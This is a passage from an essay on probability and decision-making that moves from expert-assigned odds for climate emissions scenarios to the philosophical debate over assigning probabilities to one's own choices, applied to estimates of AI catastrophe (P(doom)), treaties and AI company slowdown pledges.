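The disagreement was partly about dates. A pathway can match emissions closely for fifteen years and still be a poor guide to 2100, so Schwalm and colleagues' finding doesn't rebut the complaint about coal. It was also partly about physics, because the climate could prove more sensitive than expected and warm a great deal on moderate emissions. But Schmidt was too quick to treat the label as a side issue. Because RCP8.5 had come without a probability, its inaccurate nickname was the only guide many readers had to how likely it was.

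### Asking experts for the odds

Rennert and colleagues, working with the research institute Resources for the Future, tried to replace the government's five equally weighted scenarios with estimated probabilities, which they needed because the social cost of carbon is an average over possible futures. For emissions, they interviewed ten specialists in energy and climate policy from universities, research institutes and international organisations. Each specialist first answered questions whose answers the interviewers already knew, so that the team could give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well.

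The specialists then estimated emissions for five dates between 2050 and 2300, giving a median, a 5th and a 95th percentile, a minimum and a maximum. They also indicated how their figures for fossil-fuel emissions would change with economic growth. For a case called "Evolving Policies", they were asked to include whatever changes in climate policy they expected, so they gave overall probabilities that covered even choices governments would not face for decades. By contrast, *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) gives probabilities for a world with no additional climate policy.

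When Rennert and colleagues combined the answers, emissions on the median path fell by about half by 2100. A climate model using these estimates gave median warming of nearly 2.6°C above late-nineteenth-century levels and about a 20% chance of staying below 2°C. Emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, were above the 99th percentile throughout this century, so the specialists as a group gave emissions that high less than a 1% chance. That estimate is far more informative than arguing over whether to call such emissions "usual".

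The averages hide considerable disagreement. Assuming middling economic growth, individual specialists' median estimates of emissions in 2050 ranged from 15 to 45 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, or from a fall of more than half to a rise of more than 30%. They gave similar reasons for these very different numbers. The specialists had done well on the test questions, but skill at judging uncertainty about quantities whose values are already known is only weak evidence that anyone can foresee the climate policies of 2100.

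A separate panel of ten economists estimated long-run growth under the opposite instruction, which was to leave out the effects of further climate change and of further efforts to reduce emissions. The team would calculate climate damage later and did not want to count it twice. Only two of the ten supplied adjusted figures. Several others said their estimates reflected so many uncertain factors that they could not systematically remove those effects. These economists found it easier to say what they expected than what they would expect if one large part of the world were different, even though people often suggest conditional forecasts as the modest alternative to overall ones.

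Rennert and colleagues also say that the social cost of carbon should be based on the best estimate of future emissions, counting all future climate policies "except the one under analysis". An official considering a new fuel-economy standard would therefore account for the policies that other governments and agencies are likely to adopt, but not for the chance of adopting that standard.

### The scenarios of 2026

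Climate modelling centres periodically run a common set of scenarios so that researchers can compare their results. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the seven scenarios for the latest round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. They dropped SSP5-8.5 as "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. In the new High scenario, governments roll back existing climate policies, and Van Vuuren and colleagues state that this is not business as usual. The Medium scenario freezes policies as they stood in 2025, which leads to about 2.9°C of warming according to MatthewDahlhausen (2026), in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn against treating the Medium scenario as "most likely".

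Van Vuuren and colleagues considered giving probabilities and decided against it. They think studies like Rennert's can be valuable but rely on subjective judgements that few others in the field share. Yet they concede that plausibility is "a subjective judgment" too. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. These are already rough probabilities. They declined only to make them more precise, and Schneider would presumably have said that no one was better placed to do so.

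One of the seven scenarios, High-to-Low, comes close to the behaviour that Dessai and Hulme thought intractable. Emissions stay high until the second half of the century and then fall to net zero by 2100, perhaps because governments have seen the damage. The modellers described this possible reaction without having to predict whether it would happen.

Other researchers still assign probabilities to future climate policy. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026) derive theirs from economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon, which imply how strict policy ought to be. They then adjust for the persistent gap between what economists recommend and what governments do. An earlier version of their work, summarised by the EDHEC Climate Institute, used 5,905 estimates from 207 studies and put median warming by 2100 at around 2.7°C. That is close to Rennert and colleagues' figure, but both figures depend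 heavily on expert opinion and could share its mistakes.

### From degrees of warming to a yes-or-no catastrophe

Schneider's argument applies to P(doom) with little change. A government that does nothing about AI catastrophe acts as though the chance were negligible or the remedies useless, whether or not anyone has written down a number. One difference is that people who had no odds for climate scenarios weighted them equally, but few would give AI catastrophe a 50% chance just because it either happens or doesn't. People are more likely to leave it out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

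In Rennert and colleagues' survey, one economist's growth estimates allowed for events that would end global civilisation. The team excluded these estimates because such events were outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions of federal policy analysis, and because the estimates pulled the combined estimate towards extremes. This is defensible when the task is to price a ton of carbon. But if every official analysis limits its scope in the same way, none of them will include the risk of catastrophe.

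Grübler and Nakicenovic's advice to study all the outcomes is much less useful for a single yes-or-no event. A city can use several scenarios without odds, for instance by checking whether its drains would cope with 2°C, 3°C and 3.5°C of warming. An existential catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and listing those two outcomes provides no information. The advice is still useful for studying the different ways a catastrophe could happen and what might block each one.

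The objection from deep uncertainty is stronger for AI than for the climate. Wigley and Raper found that emissions and climate sensitivity contributed about equally to the uncertainty about warming, and physicists could at least put a range on climate sensitivity. Dessai and Hulme could therefore recommend probabilities conditional on human choices without forecasting the choices themselves. With AI, even the effect of a pause is in dispute, so refusing to forecast human choices removes only part of the difficulty.

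Climate change and AI catastrophe also differ in when people can respond. Warming is gradual, so governments in the High-to-Low scenario can watch the damage mount for decades before they change course. Nobody can change course after an irreversible catastrophe, so people could react only to smaller accidents or to warnings, including a published P(doom).

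## Can you assign a probability to your own decision?

Graham Medley told MPs in 2022 that his modellers did not know how the MPs would vote, and some of them may not have known either. Forecasters routinely assign probabilities to other people's choices, but it is harder to assign one to a choice you are still making. You may think there is a 60% chance that your sister will take a job in another city. But if you asked her while she was still deciding and she answered "60%", you might reply that it was up to her.

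Some philosophers think a person who is deciding what to do should not assign a probability to her own choice. Isaac Levi, who taught at Columbia University, gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In the weak version, someone choosing between options cannot be certain which one she will take. In the strong version, she should assign no probability to taking any of them while she deliberates. Such probabilities are called act credences.

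The ban would also cover P(doom) for anyone whose decision affects it. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), shows why by rearranging the formula for an overall probability. If an event E is more or less likely depending on whether you do A, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Ana, from the treaty example, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.05 with a treaty, 0.40 without one and 0.33 overall. The formula gives (0.33 − 0.40) / (0.05 − 0.40) = 0.2, which is her probability of a treaty. This is no problem if Ana is only an observer, but suppose she is a president whose signature alone decides whether there is a treaty. Her estimates then imply a probability of 0.2 that she will sign. If she cannot assign a probability to her own decision, she cannot hold the overall estimate of 0.33 either.

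### What does a bet on yourself reveal?

Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher, argued in 1977 that you cannot measure how likely someone thinks she is to make a choice by asking what she would pay for a bet on it. For example, someone who values tea at 10 and coffee at 8 would normally choose tea. A free bet that pays 5 if she chooses coffee makes coffee worth 13 to her, so she accepts the bet and drinks coffee. She accepts because she wants the prize, so her acceptance doesn't show how likely she had thought she was to choose coffee.

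The same thing happens if she has to pay for the ticket:

| Price | Payout if she takes coffee | Price ÷ payout | Value of coffee with the ticket | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 8 + 1 = 9 | No |
| 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Yes |

The first two tickets offer the same odds, so if her credence guided her, she would buy both or neither. She buys the third at odds that would normally indicate near-certainty, although before the offer she fully intended to drink tea. Her decision to buy depends only on whether her net gain is more than 2, the amount by which she prefers tea.

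Levi's version uses a bet on the drink she already prefers. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if she takes tea. If she takes tea, she ends up with 10.40 after buying the ticket for 0.60, or 10.01 after buying it for 0.99. The ticket is worth buying at any price below 1, so her fair price is 1. If her credence equals her fair price, she is certain that she will take tea. But on the weak version of the thesis, something you are certain you won't do is no longer an option for you. The same reasoning would eliminate every inferior option from every choice, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. To avoid this, Levi denies that she should have act credences.

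Even Levi, the best-known defender of the thesis, does not argue that a probability for your own choice is meaningless. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he thinks a person could hold such a probability while deliberating without contradiction, but that it would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in the decision.

Rabinowicz objects that Levi has tested the wrong thing. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she would be unwise to accelerate if she doubted that she would change lanes. Similarly, someone may be willing to buy the ticket for its full value *and* take tea, without being willing to buy it if she might then take coffee. Levi replied that the buyer controls both choices, so she has no room for doubt, and that if she does doubt what she will do, she is predicting and has stopped deliberating.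 His reply works well enough for choosing tea, but less well for choices that are hard to carry out.

The more damaging objection is that betting is only one way to measure belief, and sometimes a bad one. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake. The bet would lower his credence, but he had one before anyone offered the bet. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), Eriksson and Rabinowicz attribute the problem to bets that affect the event being bet on. Since falling asleep isn't a choice, the fault must lie with using bets to measure belief, not with anything special about free decisions.

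Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid the interference. The tea drinker names a price for a ticket that pays 1 if she takes tea, and promises to buy or sell it at that price, whichever the other party demands. Because she has no idea which it will be, the promise gives her no extra reason to prefer either drink. If her credence in tea is 0.8, at a price of 0.8 she would break even on average whether she bought or sold. At 0.7 she would lose 0.1 on average as the seller, and at 0.9 she would lose 0.1 on average as the buyer. If she judges the deal by its worse side, she will therefore agree only to 0.8. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant of what the other party wants, so the method has little practical use. Still, it connects act credences with betting, which Levi and Spohn had thought impossible.

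### Does the probability of an act do any work?

Spohn's other argument is simpler and, I think, better. To choose well you need to know what would follow from each option, and how likely you are to choose it makes no difference. In symbols, the expected value of an act *a* is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o),

where *o* stands for each possible outcome and V(o) for its value. P(a) appears nowhere.

Suppose you are deciding how to get to the airport. You have a 90% chance of catching your flight if you take the train and a 70% chance if you drive. If you care only about catching the flight, you should take the train. A friend who knows that you drive 80% of the time can work out that your chance of catching it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. That figure helps your friend decide whether to wait for you at your destination, but it doesn't help you decide how to travel. You would be making a mistake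 if you reasoned that you should drive because you probably will.

Most opponents of the thesis accept this much. James Joyce, a philosopher who has written at length against Levi, agrees that it is always fallacious to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should". But a credence may have other uses. Hájek thinks its main purpose is to record uncertainty, and people are uncertain about what they will do while they deliberate. Rabinowicz suggests that credences about your own acts also save effort, since you have little reason to think hard about an unattractive option that you are very unlikely to choose.

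The effort-saving use is risky because it comes close to the fallacy Joyce rejects. If your sister gives the offer little thought because she thinks she is unlikely to accept it, her prediction may come true even though she never properly compared the two cities. A government could make the same mistake by declining to study an AI treaty because it doubts it would sign one.

A technical objection to the ban is that the usual definition of P(o | a) divides by P(a), so banning P(a) seems to rule out the conditional probabilities that the decision requires. Levi and his allies can answer that conditional probabilities are basic and don't need to be defined this way. For example, you can judge how likely the train is to arrive on time without judging how likely you are to take it. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credence in the 1920s, treated conditional probabilities as basic,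 and so does Hájek, although he opposes the ban.

### Credences that vanish

Nobody would need to give up act credences if they were useless but harmless. Suppose your sister thought last week that she had a 40% chance of taking a job, and this morning she sat down to decide. On the strong version of the thesis, her 40% should disappear when she starts to deliberate, though she has learned nothing that counts against it, and a new credence should appear when she finishes. Rabinowicz and Hájek both find this implausible. On the standard account of rational belief, credences change in response to evidence, and starting to think about a question is not evidence about its answer.

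Hájek adds that news can arrive during a long deliberation. Someone choosing between two universities hears that one has raised its salary offer by $10,000. It is natural for her to think she is now more likely to accept that offer, even if she has not finished deciding.

Act credences also affect other plans. Say your sister has until the end of the month to answer the employer, but must tell her landlord on Friday whether she will renew her lease. If she renews and then takes the job, breaking the lease will cost her £1,000. If she gives up the flat and then turns the job down, finding another flat will cost her £3,000. To decide about the lease, she needs a probability that she will take the job, even though she hasn't made that decision yet. She should renew if the probability is below 75%, because at 75% the expected cost is £750 either way.

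Levi answers this by applying the thesis only to the choice a person is making at that moment. He allows her to predict her later choices as she would predict anyone else's. On Friday your sister is deciding about the lease, so she may treat the job as a later choice.

He needs that exception, as one of Rabinowicz's examples shows. Two players can either take 9 each immediately or go on. If they go on, they get 10 each if the second player cooperates and the first player then cooperates again, and nothing otherwise. Even if the first player is sure of her partner, she should go on only if she thinks she herself is more than 90% likely to cooperate at the end. A company that plans to train a powerful AI system and stop if the safety tests go badly is also relying on a prediction about itself.

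The exception makes the thesis more believable but much narrower. The thesis does not rule out assigning probabilities to next year's decisions, including your own, unless those decisions depend on what you are choosing now.

### Death in Damascus

The credence you assign to your own act can also affect the choice itself. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, given here in the version from Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023). Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death goes to the place written in his appointment book, and he is very good at predicting where people will be.

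Tereza values survival at 10 and the journey at −1. If she stays in Damascus, she gets 10 if Death goes to Aleppo and 0 if he comes to Damascus. If she flees to Aleppo, she gets 9 if he comes to Damascus and −1 if he is waiting in Aleppo.

In causal decision theory, the value of an act depends on what it would bring about. Tereza cannot change the appointment book, so she evaluates both options using the same probability, *q*, that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9(1 − q) − q, or 9 − 10q. But Death is a good predictor, so her leanings are evidence about where he will be. If he predicts correctly 99% of the time and her credence that she will flee is *f*, then q = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f).

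| Credence that she will flee | Chance that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.794 | 7.94 | 1.06 |

Whether Tereza expects to stay or flee, the other option looks far better. The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of adjustments, in which a person raises her credence that she will choose whichever option currently looks better, then re-evaluates both. In an ordinary choice, she ends up almost certain of one option. Tereza's credence that she will go to Aleppo instead settles at about 0.449, where the two options are equally good. (Khan gives 0.474, which does not follow from these payoffs.) Some philosophers hold that she simply remains undecided. Joyce would let her use a randomising device, if she has one, that sends her to Aleppo with that same probability.

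On the rival evidential theory, an act's value depends on the outcomes it would be evidence for, and Tereza's credence about what she will do again makes no difference. Staying gives her a 1% chance of 10, worth 0.1, while fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9, so she should stay. So whether act credences matter here depends on which theory of choice is right, which philosophers have not settled.

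Levi rejects the setting. He writes that a related puzzle about a reliable predictor is not a proper decision problem if deliberation crowds out prediction. This reply protects the thesis by excluding the cases that count against it. But a footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who is good at reading him faces a milder version of Tereza's problem, and he still has to decide where to kick.

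### Is the disagreement about words?

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of Levi's thesis by treating deliberation as a kind of updating. They compare this to an airport arrivals board, which shows no arrival time while it is refreshing. Travellers understand the gap and wait for it to end. Liu and Price also imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reported that afternoon that she is 75% confident would mislead his superiors, because her opinion is now in flux.

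This is a good answer to the complaint that credences cannot just vanish, but it doesn't show that they must vanish. If the constable had to decide at three o'clock whether to put a guard on the butler, Miss Marple could still give him a rough figure, and he would be better off having it. Suspending judgement for an afternoon does little harm, but governments may deliberate about AI for years, which is a long time to go without an estimate.

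Liu and Price make a deeper argument, drawing on the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone asked whether she believes it is raining will think about the weather, not her state of mind. Similarly, someone who asks herself what she is going to do will normally think about what to do. Liu and Price give the example of a hotel guest who keeps predicting that he will order toast the next day and then doesn't. One morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order it today. For a guest who is still deciding, the second question just repeats the first.

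Hájek argued that deliberators should find it easier than onlookers to assign probabilities to their choices, because they know more about themselves. But the toast example suggests that people usually learn what they are about to do by deciding, rather than by studying evidence about themselves.

But the guest could have a phone that predicts his breakfast from his past orders. Liu and Price accept that deliberation does not remove act credences if the phone counts as part of the "agent", or if a figure he remembers from yesterday counts as a "credence". They conclude that much of the dispute depends on how people use these words.

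In a second paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price apply this diagnosis to Joyce, who wrote that deliberation does not crowd out prediction but "mandates it". Joyce holds that as your sister comes to favour the job, she becomes more confident that she will decide to take it. This would normally be wishful thinking, but her belief helps to make itself true and so supplies its own evidence. Ramsey would have called her state of mind a growing intention and said that she has a belief about what she will do only once she has formed that intention. Liu and Price see little difference between these descriptions.

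They also find that Joyce accepts what they consider the important part of Levi's view. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, whatever the earlier evidence suggests. Even if your sister has turned down every previous offer, she need not conclude that she will turn down this one.

Liu and Price are probably right that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The remaining disagreement matters most when a decision is hard to carry out, because a person may sincerely decide to do something and still not do it.

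### The marathon

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova finds examples about wine and dinner too easy and borrows a harder one from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would take months of training. She has kept her past exercise resolutions about 30% of the time, so she seems to have a 30% chance of running. Believing that she will run goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

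Now suppose that she never gives up training, but the organisers allocate places by lottery and she has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner herself should not treat the two cases alike. She can't decide to win the lottery, but she can decide to keep training. If she sees her perseverance as another lottery, she is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may make her give up.

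Vavova still wants her to take the 30% into account. A heavy smoker who forgets how often people fail to quit may try to do it alone, during the most stressful month of the year. Knowing the odds can help the smoker plan better. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) similarly rejects a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation. It adds that the standards a fully strong-willed person would meet still matter, even for people who expect to fall short of them.

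It is less clear how the 30% should differ between the two cases. Vavova tentatively suggests that the runner could be more confident than 30% when success is up to her, or that her track record could be weaker evidence than the lottery odds. The first suggestion could make runners badly overconfident as a group. If a hundred runners have the same record and it is a fair guide, about thirty of them will run, however free they all are, even if each gives herself a 60% chance. The second suggestion is more reasonable, particularly if something has changed since her earlier attempts.

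A simpler explanation is that the two cases have the same overall probability but different conditional ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of people with her record find a training partner, and that 60% of those run, compared with 15% of the rest. Then

1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.30.

She can raise her chance to 60% by finding a partner, provided that partners really help and keener runners aren't just more likely to look for one. In the lottery, a partner would leave her chance at 30%. A bookmaker who knows only her record can offer the same odds on both races, but the runner can still be right to think of them differently. Similarly, Ana and Ben agreed on P(doom) but disagreed about whether a treaty would change it.

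### "Zimbabwe" and P(doom)

A critic of P(doom) on LessWrong made a similar point by asking readers for the probability that they would say "Zimbabwe" out loud to themselves in the next sixty seconds. The critic argued that an observer might do well to estimate this probability, but that readers should ask themselves what they want to say.

One commenter easily answered that the chance was close to zero, because they were alone, typing, and had no reason to speak. The critic replied that people certainly can have probabilities for outcomes they largely control. The probability here was near zero because the commenter had already chosen to stay silent, and the critic worried that a forecast can hide the choice behind it. The example therefore supports Nielsen's complaint about fatalism at AI companies. It doesn't support the charge of incoherence, and its author didn't intend it to.

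The "Zimbabwe" example is also a poor model of an AI catastrophe. Anyone can say the word at once, without help or willpower, but nobody can prevent a catastrophe just by choosing to. Levi's thesis covers only acts that a person is sure of carrying out if she chooses them. A president may be able to sign a treaty, but she can't choose whether other governments keep to it.

Most people who state a P(doom) have far less influence than a president. The commenter guessed that the difference between their own best and worst future conduct would change P(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. Imagine an engineer at an AI company who puts the risk at 25.00% if she stays and 24.99% if she resigns. Her overall probability has to be somewhere between those figures. Even if Levi is right that she should have no credence about resigning while she makes up her mind, she can still say that her P(doom)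 is about 25%. (Others in the discussion replied that her choice is tied to the choices of many people like her, which raises the separate question of who is deciding.)

She can also try to lower a probability that she thinks is high. Another commenter gave the example of a high school football captain whose team has to play professionals. The captain can look for every possible way to win and still expect to lose.

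The thesis has more force for the few people whose decisions could greatly change the risk. If President Ana is deciding whether to sign, she needs her two conditional figures, not the total. If she gave her overall 0.33 as a reason for despair, she would be making the runner's mistake of treating her own decision as a lottery, and an adviser could fairly point out that most of the danger depends on her signature. A reader's comment on Isaac's *stop talking about p doom* compares the general version of this error to treating P(doom) as a fact of nature like the Planck constant.

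Ana's adviser and everyone else waiting for her decision can still have a P(doom) while she deliberates. Ana can have one before she starts deliberating and after she has finished. Even while deliberating, she can assign probabilities to whether other governments would comply with a treaty, and her estimate of 0.05 with a treaty already depends on them.

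## Whose choices can change the outcome?

Nielsen objects to P(doom) because humanity can still choose what happens. But this gives someone a reason not to forecast only if the choice is theirs. President Ana has that choice if her signature alone decides whether there is a treaty. Very few people are in her position, and humanity can't be, because it isn't a person.

Gunnar Björnsson discusses the same gap in climate activism in *On individual and shared obligations*. Activists think that people can solve the problem together, and also that almost nobody's own actions will noticeably affect whether it gets solved. Both beliefs can be true. But the people concerned have no common procedure for making decisions, so the group isn't an agent and can't deliberate. Björnsson argues that it can still have an obligation, because its members are moral agents. This makes sense of saying "we must stop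 this", but to forecast whether we will, you have to predict what a great many separate people will do.

### How much can one person change?

The common reply to Nielsen is that hardly anyone has enough influence for the objection to matter. One LessWrong user used to tell people that it makes no sense to talk about a probability that depends on your own actions. People would ask whether the user could really shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of per cent, and the user admitted this was a pretty good reply. The commenter who answered the "Zimbabwe" question put their own influence below 0.01 percentage points. When someone objected that international action could greatly reduce the risk, the commenter agreed but said that even their greatest efforts would barely change the chance of such action.

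That answer multiplies how far a person can shift the chance of some collective action by how much the action would reduce the risk. Ana estimates that a treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points, from 40% to 5%. To change P(doom) by 0.01 percentage points, a citizen would have to change the chance of a treaty by about one in 3,500. For someone with no more influence than that, the outcome is almost entirely something to predict rather than change, much as an election is for a single voter.

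Influence that is negligible in a forecast can still be a strong reason to act. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives on average. The reply is therefore a defense of forecasting, but it isn't a reason for anyone not to try to help.

It also gets weaker as the person or body making the choice gets more powerful. The next table uses Ana's estimates of the risk with and without a treaty, and made-up figures for how much each actor could affect the chance of a treaty.

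| Who is choosing | Chance of a treaty, from worst conduct to best | Chance of catastrophe, from worst conduct to best |
|---|---|---|
| A private citizen | 20.00% to 20.03% | 33.00% to 32.99% |
| The head of a leading AI company | 18% to 24% | 33.7% to 31.6% |
| A major government | 0% to 50% | 40% to 22.5% |
| A coalition of all the governments needed | 0% to 100% | 40% to 5% |

(Ben, who thinks treaties are useless, would write 33% throughout the last column. Power over a treaty is power over the risk only if the treaty works.)

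The head of a company is still mostly predicting what others will do, but two points is too much to ignore. Company heads can evidently affect what their rivals say. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies "must slow the pace" of improvement. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, reports that Elon Musk agreed within hours and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. It adds that the same companies were still buying computing power and preparing new models as fast as ever.

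In December, Amodei said that the United States should not pause alone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but said "we should try". He can consistently say both because China's decision is not his to make. He would make Nielsen's mistake if he spoke the same way about what Anthropic will do.

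A major government can give orders to its own companies but not to foreign ones. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). He may be right about China, but Congress partly determines whether the US has a moratorium, so for him that part of the forecast is largely a decision.

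The reply fails completely for a coalition that includes every government needed, since its members would together be in President Ana's position. No such coalition exists yet. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Until the governments agree, each has to forecast what the others will do, as a citizen does.

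Another LessWrong commenter expected that if AI progress speeds up sharply, companies will use their most important systems internally, out of public view, and fewer people will control the outcome. If so, the reply would hold for even more people, and fail more badly for the few still in control. The commenter concluded that basically nobody should care about the danger, which goes too far unless ordinary people's influence falls to almost exactly zero.

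### Deciding for everyone like you

Some people think the reply leaves out part of the effect of an individual's choice. The engineer whose resignation would lower the risk from 25.00% to 24.99% may be facing the same choice as a thousand others who had similar training and read the same arguments. If her reasoning leads her to resign, similar reasoning will probably lead many of them to resign too. On this view, she should count the effect of the whole group, because the group's choice is made up of individual decisions like hers.

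Let *e* be the effect of one resignation, *N* the number of similar engineers, and *c* the amount by which her resigning raises the probability that each of the others resigns. If the effects simply add up, the total she should count is

e + N × c × e.

With e = 0.01 points, N = 1,000 and c = 0.5, this comes to 5.01 points, about five hundred times her own effect. With c = 0.01, it is 0.11 points.

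Whether she can count her colleagues' resignations when weighing her own depends on the decision theory she uses. Under causal decision theory she can't, because her resigning won't cause theirs. Under evidential decision theory she can, because her resigning is evidence that they will resign too. Tereza's choice between Damascus and Aleppo depended on the same disagreement.

The other objection is that *c* may be tiny. Two participants in the LessWrong discussion debated this without any measurements. One thought that almost no two decision-making processes are correlated in the required way. The other answered that minds resemble species on a family tree, descending from common ancestors with modifications, so close relatives should decide alike, and that people also copy ideas from one another. This partly persuaded the first participant, who still guessed that the correlation falls exponentially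 as the reasoning differs. If each relevant difference halved the correlation, ten differences would reduce it to about 0.001, and the thousand colleagues would only double the engineer's effect, to 0.02 points.

It is easy to overestimate *c* if you judge it by how often people act alike. If a frightening accident leads fifty engineers to resign, their decisions have a common cause, and an engineer who already knows about the accident learns much less about her colleagues from her own decision. She needs the correlation that remains after accounting for everything else she knows, which could be close to zero even in a group that nearly always acts together. In July 2026, for example, staff at several rival AI companies signed a joint statement that, according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The signatures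 show that many of them share a concern. They are poor evidence about whether a signatory could learn anything about the others from her own private decision to resign, particularly since the statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time.

So the argument from correlation probably means that most people have somewhat more influence than they thought, though not on the scale of a government's. Even at c = 0.5, the engineer who resigns faces a remaining risk of about 20% that she can forecast but not change.

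### Professor Procrastinate

People who do have influence face another difficulty, because what they achieve now may depend on what they do later. The standard example comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986), which adapted a case that the philosopher Holly Smith had published in 1978. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a friend's new book, since he would notice merits that others would miss. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, even though nothing prevents him from writing it.

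The outcome might be worth 10 if he accepts and writes the review, 5 if he declines and somebody else writes a duller one, and 0 if he accepts and writes nothing. Actualists judge each option by what would actually happen if he chose it. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so they think he should decline. Possibilists think he should do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to him, which is to accept and then write, so they think he should accept.

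Possibilism and actualism each have consequences that are hard to believe. Under possibilism, people can be obliged to take the first step towards a disaster they can see coming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), possibilists answer that someone who ought to accept a writing task and complete it also has a conditional obligation to decline *if* he isn't going to write. They can also agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, you should not tell him to turn right, even though that is the way he ought to turn.

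Actualism seems to let people off too lightly. In *Knowing Yourself*, Derek Baker retells the case of Sarah, who can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever. The lever has a spider on it, and although she is free to hold on, she would give up and run, and everyone would die. If she instead sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half her colleagues survive. It would be outrageous for her to justify the other deaths by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let everybody die.

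Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that Professor Procrastinate should decline to write the review, and also that he should accept and write it. He can't do both, but if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write, and the reason for declining would disappear (quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, 2009). In their view the two instructions don't conflict, because they apply to different sets of options. Baker finds this hard to accept, because an adviser who told Procrastinate to decline would surely be disagreeing with one who told him to accept and write. He concludes that common-sense morality is inconsistent about such cases.

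Governments and companies can be in Procrastinate's position. A government might consider racing to build a lead in AI, intending to stop later and use the lead for safety work. Racing and then stopping is the best outcome, agreeing to slow down now is second best, and racing without ever stopping is the worst. A possibilist recommends racing and then stopping, because the government could still choose to stop. An actualist who expects the government to keep racing takes that as given and recommends slowing down now. If the outcomes are again worth 10, 5 and 0, and the government will stop in time with probability *p*, racing has an expected value of 10*p*, so it beats slowing down only if *p* is above one half.

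A promise to stop is some evidence about *p*, but promises can lapse. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that this commitment was no longer in its policy by February 2026. But actualism doesn't always favour caution. If signing a treaty and then cheating would be worse than having no treaty, an actualist who expects cheating will advise against signing.

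Actualists and possibilists can also agree about how likely Procrastinate is to write the review. They disagree about what he should do, given that he probably won't write it. Neither side thinks his editor should expect a review merely because he could write one. Likewise, treating humanity's future failures as open is a view about what people ought to do now. It doesn't make those failures less likely, so it shouldn't lower P(doom).

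### Whose failures may you take as given?

Procrastinate's failure is his own, but most people who worry about AI expect *other* people to fail, and a possibilist can accept such failures as facts about the world. In Britta Clark's *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, ten people need to build a dam before a flood, but five refuse to work. If these five will just sit drinking coffee, the others should build the dam without them. But if they will steal the materials at night, the others may do better to prepare their own homes. The willing workers need to forecast how the unwilling ones will behave in order to decide sensibly.

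Clark also criticises some opponents of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) for inconsistency. They think present institutions are unfit to govern it but expect the same institutions to cut emissions fast enough. Someone who thinks governments are too selfish to agree on an AI pause, but trusts them to share the benefits of superintelligence, should similarly explain why they expect governments to behave differently in the two cases.

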